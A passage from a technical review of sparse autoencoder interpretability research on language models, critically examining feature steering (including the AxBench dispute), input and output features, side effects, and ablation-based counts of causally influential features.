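None of the three features improved either score when steered. The study's abstract calls the changes minimal, but steering two of the features lowered GPQA accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that steering damaged the model's answers in general. The experiment tested only three features at one steering strength, so it is weak evidence about what the features represent.

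Better scores wouldn't show that a feature represents reasoning either. As Ma and colleagues point out, steering a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and having written it, the model might then recheck its work. The feature would improve reasoning while representing only the word. The steering result from He and colleagues could have a similar explanation, since raising their feature changed the most likely first token from something like a number to "Let". A useful control would be to start the answer with "Let" without steering the feature.

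But He and colleagues have other evidence that their feature isn't tied to wording. They wrote a prompt that told the model to restate the problem using expressions such as "First" and "Therefore" but to do no calculation. The feature was less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt. Several differently worded requests to think or explain also activated it strongly. This is the best evidence in either steering study that a reasoning feature is more than a simple word detector.

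They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3 4B during step-by-step prompting. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed about as long. But the features may do more than support reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, a 2026 study of similar features, found that suppressing them nearly eliminated the boxed format for final answers and sharply reduced mathematical notation. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from damaged formatting, and suppressing 25 equally active control features would help to measure how much.

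He et al. describe their Llama feature as a signal that the model has entered a reasoning mode. Its activity was almost uncorrelated with whether an answer was correct (−0.02 with the step-by-step prompt). So the feature may make the model start writing out steps without representing what the steps involve.

### Patching features between prompts

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested causal effects by patching instead of steering. They gave two Pythia models GSM8K problems, either alone or after three examples worked step by step. At the last prompt token, they copied feature values from the run with examples into the run without them, then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

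In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, copying 20 features usually made the correct answer more likely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effects varied widely and were often harmful. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, so a large difference did not reliably indicate a large causal effect. In one comparison, the log-probability rose by 4.3 with random features and by 1.2 with those that differed most.

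Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. That fits Ma and colleagues' model, but Chen and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt. If each run's values came from its own SAE, features with the same number needn't correspond, and ranking them by their differences would mean little. The worked examples could also make the correct answer more likely by showing the model what form an answer takes, rather than by improving its reasoning. Measuring the log-probability of a wrong numerical answer as well would help to separate these two explanations.

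### Reasoning beyond cue words

Models do represent more about reasoning than the presence of cue words. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided chains of thought into passages and had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or breaking a problem into parts. A probe on Qwen3 8B's activations identified the operations with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier based on word counts. On passages containing words typical of a different operation, the probe still scored 0.919.

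The probe may partly rely on phrasing that word counts miss, because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 passages. But the result makes it unlikely that the activations contain only information about cue words. Like other probing results, it shows that information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it.

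Some SAE features can capture reasoning even without the cue words that usually signal it. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so each feature had to describe a passage instead of a single token. After they removed the cue words from test passages, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. Both kinds learned from the same model and text, so the token-level SAEs' dependence on cue words comes at least partly from their training.

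## Steering with features: the AxBench dispute

Early demonstrations of steering, such as the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, used hand-picked features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested hundreds of features and compared them with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. The SAE features did badly. Two later studies attributed the poor results to how the features had been chosen and labelled, and both got much higher scores.

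### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatic labels for the features of the Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For methods that need training, they collected 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

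To steer, they added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

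They also measured how well most methods detected the concept in text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
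| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to get a steering vector. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. This method beat the labelled SAE features on average, but won only 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Some other simple vectors, including the probe's direction, did worse than the SAE features.

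Comparing the detection and steering columns is more informative about causal use than the ranking, because it shows that a direction can detect a concept very well and still be nearly useless for producing it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose a better SAE feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

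The low detection score of the original features also suggests that many of their labels were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens rather than broader concepts, and that this partly explains the SAE results. If a feature promotes something other than what its label describes, steering with it earns no credit. The trained methods don't have this problem because they learn from examples of what the label describes.

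### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many features mainly detect patterns in the input, and that others mainly affect what the model writes. To tell the two kinds apart, they start with the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote if it skipped the remaining layers and went straight to the model's output, a shortcut known as the logit lens.

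The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also on this list. If T is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly and ℓ is the list, then

S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|.

The output score measures whether steering really promotes the listed tokens. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

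P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score, S_out, is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token the model might plausibly choose, and the score is roughly the probability that steering adds.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. A feature at layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength turned "She saw" into a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

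In a sample of 100 features per layer from each of the two Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

The term "output feature" doesn't cover every feature that affects the output, however. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", but "school" evidently didn't count towards the feature's output score. The score therefore misses features whose effects depend on what later layers do with them. This probably explains part of the pattern across layers, since a feature near the end has few layers left to transform its effect.

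To test whether the output score helps with steering, they applied it to AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B and dropped every feature that scored below 0.1.

| Layer | SAE features in AxBench | Repeated without the filter | With the filter | LoRA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 | 1.072 |

The filtered scores are about three times as high as those in AxBench. But Arad and colleagues also got higher scores than AxBench when they repeated the experiment without a filter, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an inconsistent judge. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

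Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so when the filter drops a feature, it also drops that concept from the SAE average. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all the concepts. The result shows that SAE steering works fairly well for some concepts and that a quick test can identify them, but the filter doesn't provide better features for the rest. Scoring LoRA on the same reduced set would make the comparison fair.

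Later work supports the basic distinction. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe separately what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, and then relate the two. In their illustrative example, a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the Gemma 2 2B features for which both were reliable. A language model made these judgements, though a second model mostly agreed with it. On AxBench, the agent was also better than the output score at selecting features for steering.

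Feature splitting also makes it harder to choose which features to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so a ranking by association can miss useful ones.

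### New labels from Stack Exchange

The second reply kept the benchmark's scoring but changed how features get their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They replaced the automatic descriptions with these tags, using the following procedure:

1. For each feature and post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature fires. The feature "predicts" a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, which they chose separately for each pair of feature and tag.
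2. Score each pair with a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs for each forum.

The modified score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = 999π / (1 − π),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts with the tag. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false positive costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that rarely fire on posts without the tag.

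They made other changes at the same time. They used wider and sparser SAEs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They set each feature to a fixed value instead of adding to the activation, and used 20 instructions per feature to choose and test that value. They say that choosing a strength for each feature departs from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen one for each concept.

On several forums, the average steering score was about the same as LoRA's in AxBench. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and SAE features between 0.14 and 0.19, so scores on the best forums were three to four times what SAE features had scored in AxBench. Prompting still did better. The results held up at layer 17, which the researchers had not used to tune the procedure, but they couldn't get steering to work well with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

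Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and a one-word topic such as "baseball" is probably easier to work into an answer than many Neuronpedia descriptions. Keeping only the 50 best pairs per forum again restricts the test to concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. But easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement, because SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept with the new labels, whereas it had scored clearly lower with Neuronpedia labels.

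More surprisingly, leaving out the output score, the only selection step that involves an intervention, hardly made steering worse. Features chosen only because they fire on posts about a topic usually made the model write about that topic. This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that a feature's activations are little help in predicting whether it steers well. The results may differ because the two studies selected different kinds of feature. A high input score identifies features tied to particular tokens, while the Stack Exchange procedure selects features that fire throughout a post. A feature that stays active through a discussion of baseball could well help the model predict more words about baseball.

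With an "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned a high score of 1.5. With a "China" feature active, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing and scored 0 for ignoring the instruction. The judge also made mistakes. With a "cavalry" feature active, the model changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, but the judge gave it no credit for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging the model, more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

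### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering, as they should be if a readable label is a good guide to a feature's effects. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each one an automatic interpretability score and an AxBench steering score based on 100 of its features.

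The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. In a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one would thus also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was not significant at any of the four highest L0 levels.

The researchers then selected features by how much they change the model's confidence. With p_max as the probability of the model's most likely next token, their measure is

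ΔC = log p_max (before steering) − log p_max (during steering).

A large value in either direction means that amplifying the feature makes the model much more or much less certain. The measure doesn't use the feature's label.

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

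By these figures, selecting features by ΔC beat selecting them by output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The study's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may inflate the results.

After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Keeping the best of several groups adds noise, which alone could weaken the correlation. Even so, neither figure would justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

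### Features that carry a value and features that serve a function

AxBench gives a feature a high score for pushing the model towards one fixed concept, but some features may have an important job that doesn't involve doing this. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes value-like features, which carry the same information in any context, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. For example, a feature for Paris would be value-like, whether the text is about capital cities or holidays, while one that helps the model copy an earlier word would be pointer-like.

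To find pointer-like features in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one, the model had to repeat the word that had followed a random sequence earlier. Another used rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The researchers kept features that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many prompts and answers. For value-like features, they used those selected by a method for changing which country the model assigns to a city. The two sets had no features in common.

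They then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. A feature with a fixed effect would change the scores in the same direction each time. But a feature can do the same job in every context and still change the scores in different directions. Suppose a copying feature adds 1 to the score of whichever word the model should copy. Removing it changes the scores of "apple" and "car" by (−1, 0) when the model should copy "apple" and by (0, −1) when it should copy "car", and these two changes are perpendicular.

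Of the 239 pointer-like features the study counted across tasks and SAE designs, only three had one consistent direction of effect, and three had effects confined to a few directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. Consistent directions were also rare among value-like features. The three SAE designs had 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750. But 14% to 36% of value-like features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For instance, removing a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and of other languages in another.

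These results come from one layer of one model, and the sets of value-like features are so large that many may have little to do with countries. If a feature's effect is tiny, its direction could be mostly noise. But the pointer-like features clearly matter as groups, since ablating them together lowered the model's accuracy.

A copying feature would almost certainly fail the steering tests above, because the prompt "In my experience," contains no sequence for it to complete and no list of 20 tokens could describe what it promotes. A feature's poor steering performance is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

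### Side effects on other concepts

AxBench also has no rating for unwanted changes. An answer can score full marks for mentioning baseball even if steering also changed its tense or made it gloomier. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects with about 380,000 generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

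Judged by when they fired, the features looked well separated. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers then took the feature most strongly correlated with each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and steered with it at five times its maximum activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. They define selectivity as

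|change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|.

On Gemma 2 2B, with the concepts only weakly correlated in the training sentences, selectivity averaged 0.25 for SAEs with the older sum-of-strengths penalty and 0.45 for top-k SAEs. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical one changed about half as much as the target. Some features were much more selective than average, but the firing patterns had not indicated side effects this large.

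Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. Each feature affects several concepts by itself. The high steering strength may exaggerate the side effects, and the probes measure what can be decoded at the last layer, not what the model writes. But the intended effects were measured with the same probes at the same strength, so a researcher who accepts those as evidence about a feature has to accept the side effects too.

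### Steering and ordinary inputs

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm that a label is the true one. Such steering shows that the label doesn't merely reflect a quirk of the dataset. But as with the code-error feature, it doesn't show what the feature does at its usual strength.

A method can steer a model well without using one of the model's own features. ReFT-r1 trains its directions to change the model's output, and they outperformed SAE features by a wide margin in AxBench. That result is only weak evidence about whether the model relies on those directions when nobody is steering it. AxBench therefore ranks methods by how well they control the model, and its ranking is not evidence about which method best identifies what drives the model's behaviour.

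Small steering changes can keep a model closer to ordinary use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) chose directions by a statistical coefficient and moved them up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation. The median change in the probability of the model's answer was between 0.02% and 0.09%. The coefficients were about a hundred times as large as the measured effects, while attribution predicted the effects well. Directions chosen in another way might have larger effects, but a strong association can't replace a measurement of the effect.

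The Stack Exchange features are good candidates for a direct test because they fire on real posts about a topic and also make the model write about it. Researchers could ablate the "baseball" feature on new baseball posts and check whether this hurts the model's predictions of baseball words more than ablating control features that are equally active on the same tokens. A clearly larger drop would show that the feature contributes at its natural strength, but neither reply to AxBench ran this test.

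## Counting the features that affect output in Gemma 2 and GPT-2

Ablating a "baseball" feature tests the effect of one feature. Researchers have also tried to estimate how many of an SAE's features affect the model's output at all. If a smaller share of features affects the output as SAEs get wider, a wider SAE describes more of what the model represents without explaining much more of its behaviour.

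### A count at seven widths

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, made such a count at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used Gemma Scope SAEs of seven widths, chosen to have about the same L0, and ran the model on 200 passages of up to 512 tokens from the Pile. For each SAE, they counted the features that fire on more than one token in 10,000, and then the features with high attribution. Their attribution score for feature i is

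a_i = average of |gradient × f_i|

where the gradient measures how quickly the model's next-token probabilities shift as the feature's strength changes. They set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores in the narrowest SAE, which was about 0.0000036, and used that same number for the other six.

| SAE width | Features above the threshold | Share of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.0% |
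| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of features that fire grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold.

Sarkar and Deka attribute the initial dip in the count, at a width of 65,536, to feature splitting. If the threshold is 3 and a feature with a score of 5 splits into two with scores of 2.5, the count drops by one although the model hasn't changed. They suggest that even wider SAEs have enough features to cover the split direction again. This explanation is plausible but untested. They hadn't saved the decoder directions needed to check which features had split, so they could only compare attribution scores.

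Averaging the score over the text also affects the main result, because a feature that fires half as often needs twice the effect each time to reach the threshold. Wider SAEs mostly add rarer features, so the number of influential features could grow more slowly than SAE width even if every new feature mattered whenever it fired. But in three of four SAE designs that Sarkar and Deka examined, rarely firing features were more likely to count as influential.

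### How much depends on the threshold

The starting count of 328 is 2% of 16,384, so it is not a finding. Sarkar and Deka also report 328 influential features in Gemma 2 9B and describe about 98% of active features in Llama 3.1 8B as inert, but they set the threshold at each model's own top 2%. These figures therefore don't measure what share of features matters, and only the growth in the count across widths could have come out differently.

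That growth depends on where the threshold is. Sarkar and Deka repeated the count with looser and stricter ones:

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth from narrowest to widest SAE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 times |
| 0.3 | 12.3 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 4.4 times |

At the loosest threshold, the number of influential features grew faster than the number of features that fire. The researchers had decided in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of the five thresholds. It did so for only three, and they report the test as failed. They argue that the loose thresholds let in noise. But in another sweep, described in their appendix, growth stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3.

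Holding L0 fixed matters even more. With Gemma Scope's standard SAEs, whose L0 varies with width, the count rose from 328 to 28,801, about an 88-fold increase. Sarkar and Deka treat this as an artefact of more features firing on each token. Fixing L0 removes that problem, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that forcing a wide SAE to use few features at a time can itself cause splitting.

Attribution may also not measure causal effects well enough. On 1,000 features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of patching, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. The correlation with the effects of setting features to zero was only 0.36, and with the effects of setting them to their average it was 0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero. The 0.36 is a problem because gradient times activity is an estimate of the effect of setting a feature to zero. Its reported significance (p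 = 0.01) implies a sample of only about 50 features, so the true correlation could be quite different.

Attribution did better in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, which ablated single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. This test is easier than Sarkar and Deka's because it excludes ablations with no effect and requires predicting only the direction of the change. It also uses the score of one known answer, whereas Sarkar and Deka measured changes to all next-token probabilities on general text.

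Sarkar and Deka also fitted a curve to estimate how many influential features an unlimited SAE would find:

N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ))

where m is the width, κ is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the count approaches it. The fit gave a ceiling of 1,990. But it has two free parameters and uses only four widths, leaving out the dip and everything before it, and the 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130. The researchers consider the ratio of the ceiling to the layer's 2,304 dimensions, 0.86, more robust than the ceiling itself. Dividing by a constant doesn't reduce the uncertainty, though. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.2, and a layer can't have more influential dimensions than it has dimensions.

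The paper's controls suggest that the counts don't identify the model's own causal units. Replacing the narrowest SAE's decoder directions with random ones still left 225 features above the threshold. A random encoder, which made nearly every feature fire, raised the count to 3,040. In a separate test on toy data with 50 known influential directions, none of the 24 trained SAEs recovered any of those directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counted as a match.

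The claim that survives is that, at a fixed L0 and a fairly strict threshold, features with high attribution on these passages increase more slowly than features that fire. Slow growth also appeared in three other sets of SAEs, where a 16-fold increase in width raised the count by only 1.3 to 1.6 times. A measure without a threshold,

(Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²,

points the same way. It equals n when n features share the attribution equally, and it stayed at about 280 as the SAEs widened. It gives little weight to small effects, however. If one feature has a score of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the measure is about 4, although the hundred small features account for half the total.

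### Ablating features for single tokens

Cho and colleagues ablated features directly, so their results don't depend on a gradient. The single-token features they studied are rare. Judged by the tokens that activate them most, 364 of the 294,912 features in GPT-2 Small's SAEs (about 0.12%) were single-token features, and 331 of those were in the first layer. For the ablations, they instead chose features whose decoder direction closely matches one token's embedding. They then measured how removing each feature changed the model's score for that token, averaged over the places where the feature fired.

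A layer counts as significant in the table if removing its single-token features lowered the token's score more than removing other features of similar strength did. "Rank recovered" is the share of features whose token stayed within about twice its original rank.

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median change in score | Rank recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
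| Gemma 2 2B | Batch top-k | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Batch top-k | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds against any other token by about 0.25%. An effect that small can still be statistically significant across hundreds of features and thousands of passages, so "necessary" is a strong word for it. The large effect in Llama lowers the odds by about 31%.

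Cho and colleagues describe LlamaScope features as redundant because the token's rank usually recovers, but these features also had the largest median effect on the final score. The two measures can give different results because the researchers calculated rank directly from the ablated layer, skipping the rest of the model, and because a token can lose part of its score without dropping many places. Whether the features are redundant therefore depends on which measure one uses.

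The average drop also changes with depth, but the direction differs between models. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, it grew from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last. Early ablations disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as late ones. In Llama, the average drop fell from a maximum of 1.83 at layer 1 to 0.11 at layer 30.

Part of the effect may come from how the researchers selected features. Removing a direction that closely matches a token's embedding could lower the token's score whatever the feature is for. As controls, they also ablated the other features whose directions were most similar to the same embedding. Ablating single-token features still caused significantly larger drops in eight of nine comparisons. But the controls were often a poor match, and at layer 1 of Llama ablating them caused an average drop of 1.32, compared with 1.91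 for the single-token features.

The output measure is also narrow. When a feature fires on "sovereign", the model is predicting the next word, but the test measures the score for "sovereign" itself, so it would miss a feature that helps the model predict "nation". The apostrophe feature described by Cunningham and colleagues mainly promotes "s", so it could look unimportant on this test even though the model's predictions depend on it.

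### Features that match a concept but never fire

A feature can also have no effect because it never fires on the concept whose direction it matches, as Bal found in a toy network.

Bal's abstract states that in a poor SAE, up to 77% of the features that passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, were causally inert. The experiment doesn't support that figure, which comes from the 17 of 22 concepts whose best-matching feature never fired. Only one of those 17 matches had passed the test, and most of the others were bad matches. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over numerical settings, 17% of the features that passed in the poor SAE were inert.

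| Setting | Concepts | Features that passed | Passed but never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, good SAE | 22 | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Toy network, poor SAE, repeated | 22 | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| GPT-2 Small, one layer | 83 | 7 | 1 (14%) |

In the repeated run, one of the poor SAE's counts depended on the computer, because one feature was almost exactly at the threshold for firing. With the Windows version of the same software, 4 of 19 features were inert.

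For GPT-2 Small, Bal wrote eight prompts with each concept and eight without, on subjects from astronomy to beekeeping, and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. One of the seven features was inert, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate, since the exact 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The features also weren't necessarily specific to their target concepts, because the median effect of ablation on the target concept was 1.63 times the average effect on other concepts, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34.

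Seventy-six concepts had no good match. The SAE may lack features for them, or sixteen prompts may be too few to estimate a concept's direction reliably. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which fits either explanation.

### Training features to have effects

Other features fire as their labels predict but don't affect the output when changed. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes examples in two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages with known grammars.

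One language consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, so a model has to track how many more expressions are needed. One SAE feature fires exactly when one more is needed. The researchers fixed this feature at zero, at its maximum strength and at the negative of that maximum while the model completed four sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model wrote the right number every time. In a language of simple English sentences, changing a feature for adjectives likewise had almost no visible effect on the kinds of words the model wrote.

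The model was running on the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error couldn't have carried the missing count. Other features could have, because the researchers didn't change them. Changing this one feature wasn't enough to alter the count, but the feature may still have contributed to it.

As a remedy, Menon and colleagues added a third term to the SAE's training loss:

‖g(λf + (1 − λ)f′) − [λg(f) + (1 − λ)g(f′)]‖²

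Here f and f′ are the lists of feature strengths for two similar tokens in the same sequence, λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and g is the rest of the model, which turns features into next-token scores. The term is small if mixing two tokens' features gives the same result as mixing their outputs. Suppose there is one feature, g(f) = max(0, f − 1), and λ = 0.5. Strengths of 0 and 2 give outputs of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average strength is 1, which gives an output of 0, so the added loss is 0.25.

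With this term, the SAE learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as predicted. For instance, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely to come next. The model also wrote far fewer grammatical sentences once the output had shifted noticeably.

The method didn't find such features in the arithmetic language or in a language of nested brackets. Menon and colleagues think this is because the new term favours features with simple, proportional effects. In their English grammar, the options after an adjective are always the same, but the options after a noun depend on its role in the sentence. Counting missing expressions or open brackets also requires context. The term is also zero for a feature with no effect, so it rewards simplicity rather than size.

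Attribution is a more direct training signal. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) worked with the same layer of Gemma 2 2B as Sarkar and Deka. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 features, ranked the features in its innermost group by attribution to the next-token loss, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total attribution. They then copied those features' encoder directions into a new SAE and held them fixed while training it. After seven rounds of this, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two.

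SAEs built around these 197 features scored better on several SAEBench tests than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. In the main version, however, the 197 didn't count towards the limit on active features, which may explain some of the improvement. Only features in the innermost group were candidates, so 197 isn't an estimate of how many features matter in that layer. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that influential features will reappear in a new SAE, but retraining around them makes them easier to find again.

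### Inert on which prompts, and by which measure

A feature that has no effect in one experiment can be important in another. Sarkar and Deka showed this with 56 features that earlier research had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. When they computed attribution on sentences written for that task, 55 ranked in the top 5% of features. On general text, the same method found only 4% of them. The rest would count as inert in a survey of general text, although the model uses them to choose between "is" and "are".

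Features can also look inert because the experiment measures the wrong output or token position. In Cho and colleagues' study, removing the control features left the chosen token's rank essentially unchanged at least 99.96% of the time. These were ordinary features with no particular connection to that token, so they may well have affected others. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, about a third of the features selected in GPT-2 and the Gemma models had a noticeable attribution even though a probe at the last token predicted no effect. Almost all of these features fire only on earlier tokens.

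A test that looks only for lost accuracy can also miss a feature that matters, because ablating a feature can make the right answer more likely. In the same study, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the task hardly changed this probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results.

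Redundancy is harder to deal with, because no choice of prompt or output measure removes it. Ablating one feature at a time can miss every feature whose effect another feature can reproduce. Ablating features together avoids this but doesn't give a count. For example, the joint effect of the nine features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* doesn't show how many would have seemed important if ablated alone.

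A joint ablation, which removes all the features below the threshold at once, could still test the width sweep. In the narrowest SAE, this would remove about 16,000 features and keep 328. If the model still predicted text nearly as well, the threshold would have separated the influential features from the rest. If its predictions became much worse, many of the removed features would matter together, even though each one's individual effect is below the threshold.

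## Subject-verb agreement and two-step questions: features traced through circuits

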